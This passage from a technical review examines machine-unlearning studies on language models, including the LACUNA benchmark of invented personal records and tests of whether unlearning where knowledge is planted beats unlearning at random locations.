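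They did this with two models, four unlearning objectives and five random seeds. Two measures for each combination of model and objective gave 16 comparisons. The true location did better in nine and the wrong one in seven, and no difference was close to significant (every p-value was above 0.3). Five seeds could miss a small advantage, but with NPO on Llama, for example, the trade-off scores were 0.619 for the true location and 0.625 for the wrong one. A test on invented personal records gave a similar result, with scores of 0.482 and 0.473.

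This is surprising because only the vectors at the true location changed in step 2. Restoring their old values would recreate the reference model exactly, and no change elsewhere could do that. But the unlearning objectives don't specify the old values. Most of them only reward different outputs, which many settings of the weights can produce. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained the MLP outputs in every layer to match the reference model's. Even then, training the wrong location could match the reference about as well as training the true one.

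### A test bed with personal data

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted knowledge on a larger scale and measured whether unlearning methods changed the right weights. They used two open models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, and the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers of 1,200 invented people.

They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. The embeddings, normalisation layers and last two transformer layers were not eligible. During further training, text about a person could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. They included the ordinary text to preserve general ability, which INJ had not tried to do. Three groups became the forget set and three the retain set, so the forget set occupied 15% of the eligible weights. With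 masks of only 1% or 2% per group, neither model memorised enough.

To measure precision, they scored each weight by how much unlearning had changed it, or by how far it had reversed the change made during planting. The AUC is the probability that a random weight from the forget set's 15% scores higher than a random weight from outside:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_{\text{inside}} > s_{\text{outside}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{inside}} = s_{\text{outside}})$$

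A method that ignores location gets 0.5 and a perfectly precise one gets 1. Boglioni and colleagues tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported each method's best result.

They tested MemFlex, the editing method AlphaEdit, and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that can change any weight. They compared these with OracleGrad, which applies gradient difference only to the 15% that they knew held the forget set. The table gives results for email addresses. The forget and retain columns show the share of address tokens that the model still predicted correctly.

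| Model | Method | Forget | Retain | Change in MMLU (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B | OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 9.8% | 100.0% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
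| 7B | OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

OracleGrad could only change the right weights, so its AUC of 0.915 is high by construction. The AUC probably falls short of 1 because some of those weights didn't change. The AUCs of the ordinary methods are more informative, and they were at or barely above chance. SimNPO removed most of the email addresses from the 1B model while changing the weights that held them hardly more than the others.

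The scores of exactly 0.500 are weaker evidence against AlphaEdit and MemFlex than they seem, because these methods choose whole matrices or modules, while the planted weights are scattered at random through every matrix. About 15% of the weights in any matrix belong to the forget set, so choosing between matrices can't raise the AUC. A method could do better only by changing the planted weights more than the other weights in the same matrix, and Boglioni and colleagues found no sign of that. Planting the data in whole heads and neurons would have been a fairer test for these methods, and in early trials the models memorised about as well that way.

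Boglioni and colleagues tested how long the forgetting lasted by retraining each model on question-and-answer pairs about other people, then asking up to 200 times for each forgotten address. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set, those unlearned with SimNPO leaked fewer addresses, and those unlearned with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. The ranking varied by type of data. SimNPO and OracleGrad were equally resistant on the numerical fields, and the 7B model unlearned with MemFlex leaked no phone numbers.

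AlphaEdit's leaks are partly due to incomplete forgetting, because the 1B model still predicted 63% of the tokens before any retraining. SimNPO's resistance in the 7B model could be partly generic damage, since its MMLU score fell by 25 to 31 points, depending on the field. The most useful comparison is between MemFlex and OracleGrad in the 7B model, which have identical forget, retain and MMLU results for email addresses. But MemFlex damaged the model more, leaving it far less certain of retained addresses that it still ranked first. The probability of those addresses was 0.0% after MemFlex and 99.9% after OracleGrad.

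This comparison lacks a random mask of the same size. OracleGrad differs from the other methods in its objective and in the number of weights it can change, as well as their location. Its mask also confines it to the forget set's weights and so protects every weight reserved for the retain set, an advantage real unlearning wouldn't have. The right control would apply gradient difference to a random 15% chosen from the weights that hold neither set. If that model forgot and retained as much as OracleGrad but leaked more, location would be the likely reason.

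### A good place to intervene

The parameters that hold knowledge may not be the best ones to change when unlearning it. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted facts in either Qwen2.5-7B's own weights or a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices that training adds alongside those weights. Their search method correctly identified where the facts had been planted in 17 of 18 pairs. They then ran NPO in each place, with about six million adjustable parameters both times.

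Unlearning through the adapter worked better for 35 of 36 facts. Intervening where the fact was held worked better for only 17, which is no better than chance. But that figure had to be close to half if each place held half the facts, as the pairs suggest, and one place was almost always better for unlearning. The experiment shows that some parameters are much easier to train than others, and that this can outweigh location. It doesn't show that location has no effect when the parameters are otherwise alike, but the second experiment by Lee and colleagues tested that case, with much the same result.

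Qian and colleagues also compared ten ways of choosing value vectors, including choosing them at random. They scored each method by subtracting the collateral damage from the amount forgotten. On facts from TOFU, random choice came third with both NPO and SimNPO. It beat a method that ranked vectors by how strongly they seemed to store the target. On the 7B LACUNA model, random choice came last with SimNPO and ninth with NPO, where it scored 5.11 and the best method scored 6.54.

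Choosing the value vectors carefully helped on LACUNA, but not because it found the planted weights. Those weights are scattered so evenly that nearly every value vector contains about the same share. The better vectors must have had some other advantage, such as being more active when the model answers that kind of question. The advantage also depended on the unlearning objective, since the method that ranked first with NPO ranked eighth with SimNPO.

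### Lasting removal

Unlearning on located parameters does not reliably give better output scores than unlearning on randomly chosen ones. The main exception is that edits to lookup blocks carried over to a new question format better than edits to random blocks did.

Location could still affect whether the knowledge stays lost. Unlearning can remove what the planted weights contribute to an answer, or it can override that contribution using other weights, as an edit can. The model gives the same answers either way, but further training on other people's addresses could undo an override and bring the forgotten address back, which can't happen if the contribution itself is gone.

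This would reconcile the null result of Lee and colleagues, who didn't test relearning, with the durability of OracleGrad. It is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Boglioni and colleagues had no random mask, and Guo and colleagues found only a small difference when they compared relearning after located and random edits. Editing the true location also doesn't guarantee that a fact is removed. An objective that only rewards different outputs can hide the fact within the weights that hold it, for example by changing how the model responds to the name while leaving most of the address intact.

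Combining the two planted designs could settle the question. A researcher could unlearn the same facts at the true location and at several wrong ones, stopping each run at the same levels of utility and forgetting. All the models, including the reference model, would then get the same light retraining.

### Planted and natural knowledge

Even a clear result on planted knowledge might not apply to what a model learns in ordinary training. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises evidence that memorised passages have no single location. In this account, certain words in a passage trigger parts of what follows, and the model's general language ability fills in the rest. If so, no small set of weights holds the passage, and it may be impossible to remove the passage without harming other abilities.

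Text about the invented people made up roughly 44% of LACUNA's training mixture, far more than any real person's details would. Even so, both models memorised less than they did when the same text could change every weight. Lee and colleagues chose 10% of the vectors partly because training then worked about as well as unrestricted training, but they acknowledge their findings may not carry over to ordinary training.

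Planting facts at random locations may also make location look less important than it is. Lee and colleagues chose both the true and the wrong location at random, so the two differed only in that one held the facts. Ordinary training presumably puts facts where the architecture makes them useful, such as in the early MLP blocks that respond to an athlete's name, and those blocks might be a good place to intervene for the same reason. This would explain why unlearning natural facts worked better on lookup blocks than on random blocks, while targeting the true location made no difference for planted facts.

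The correlation between INJ and DEL is some evidence, though, that planted and natural memories are alike, at least for ranking search methods. Boglioni and colleagues also suggest confining sensitive data to chosen parameters from the start, instead of searching for it afterwards. The location would then be known in advance, as it is in these experiments.
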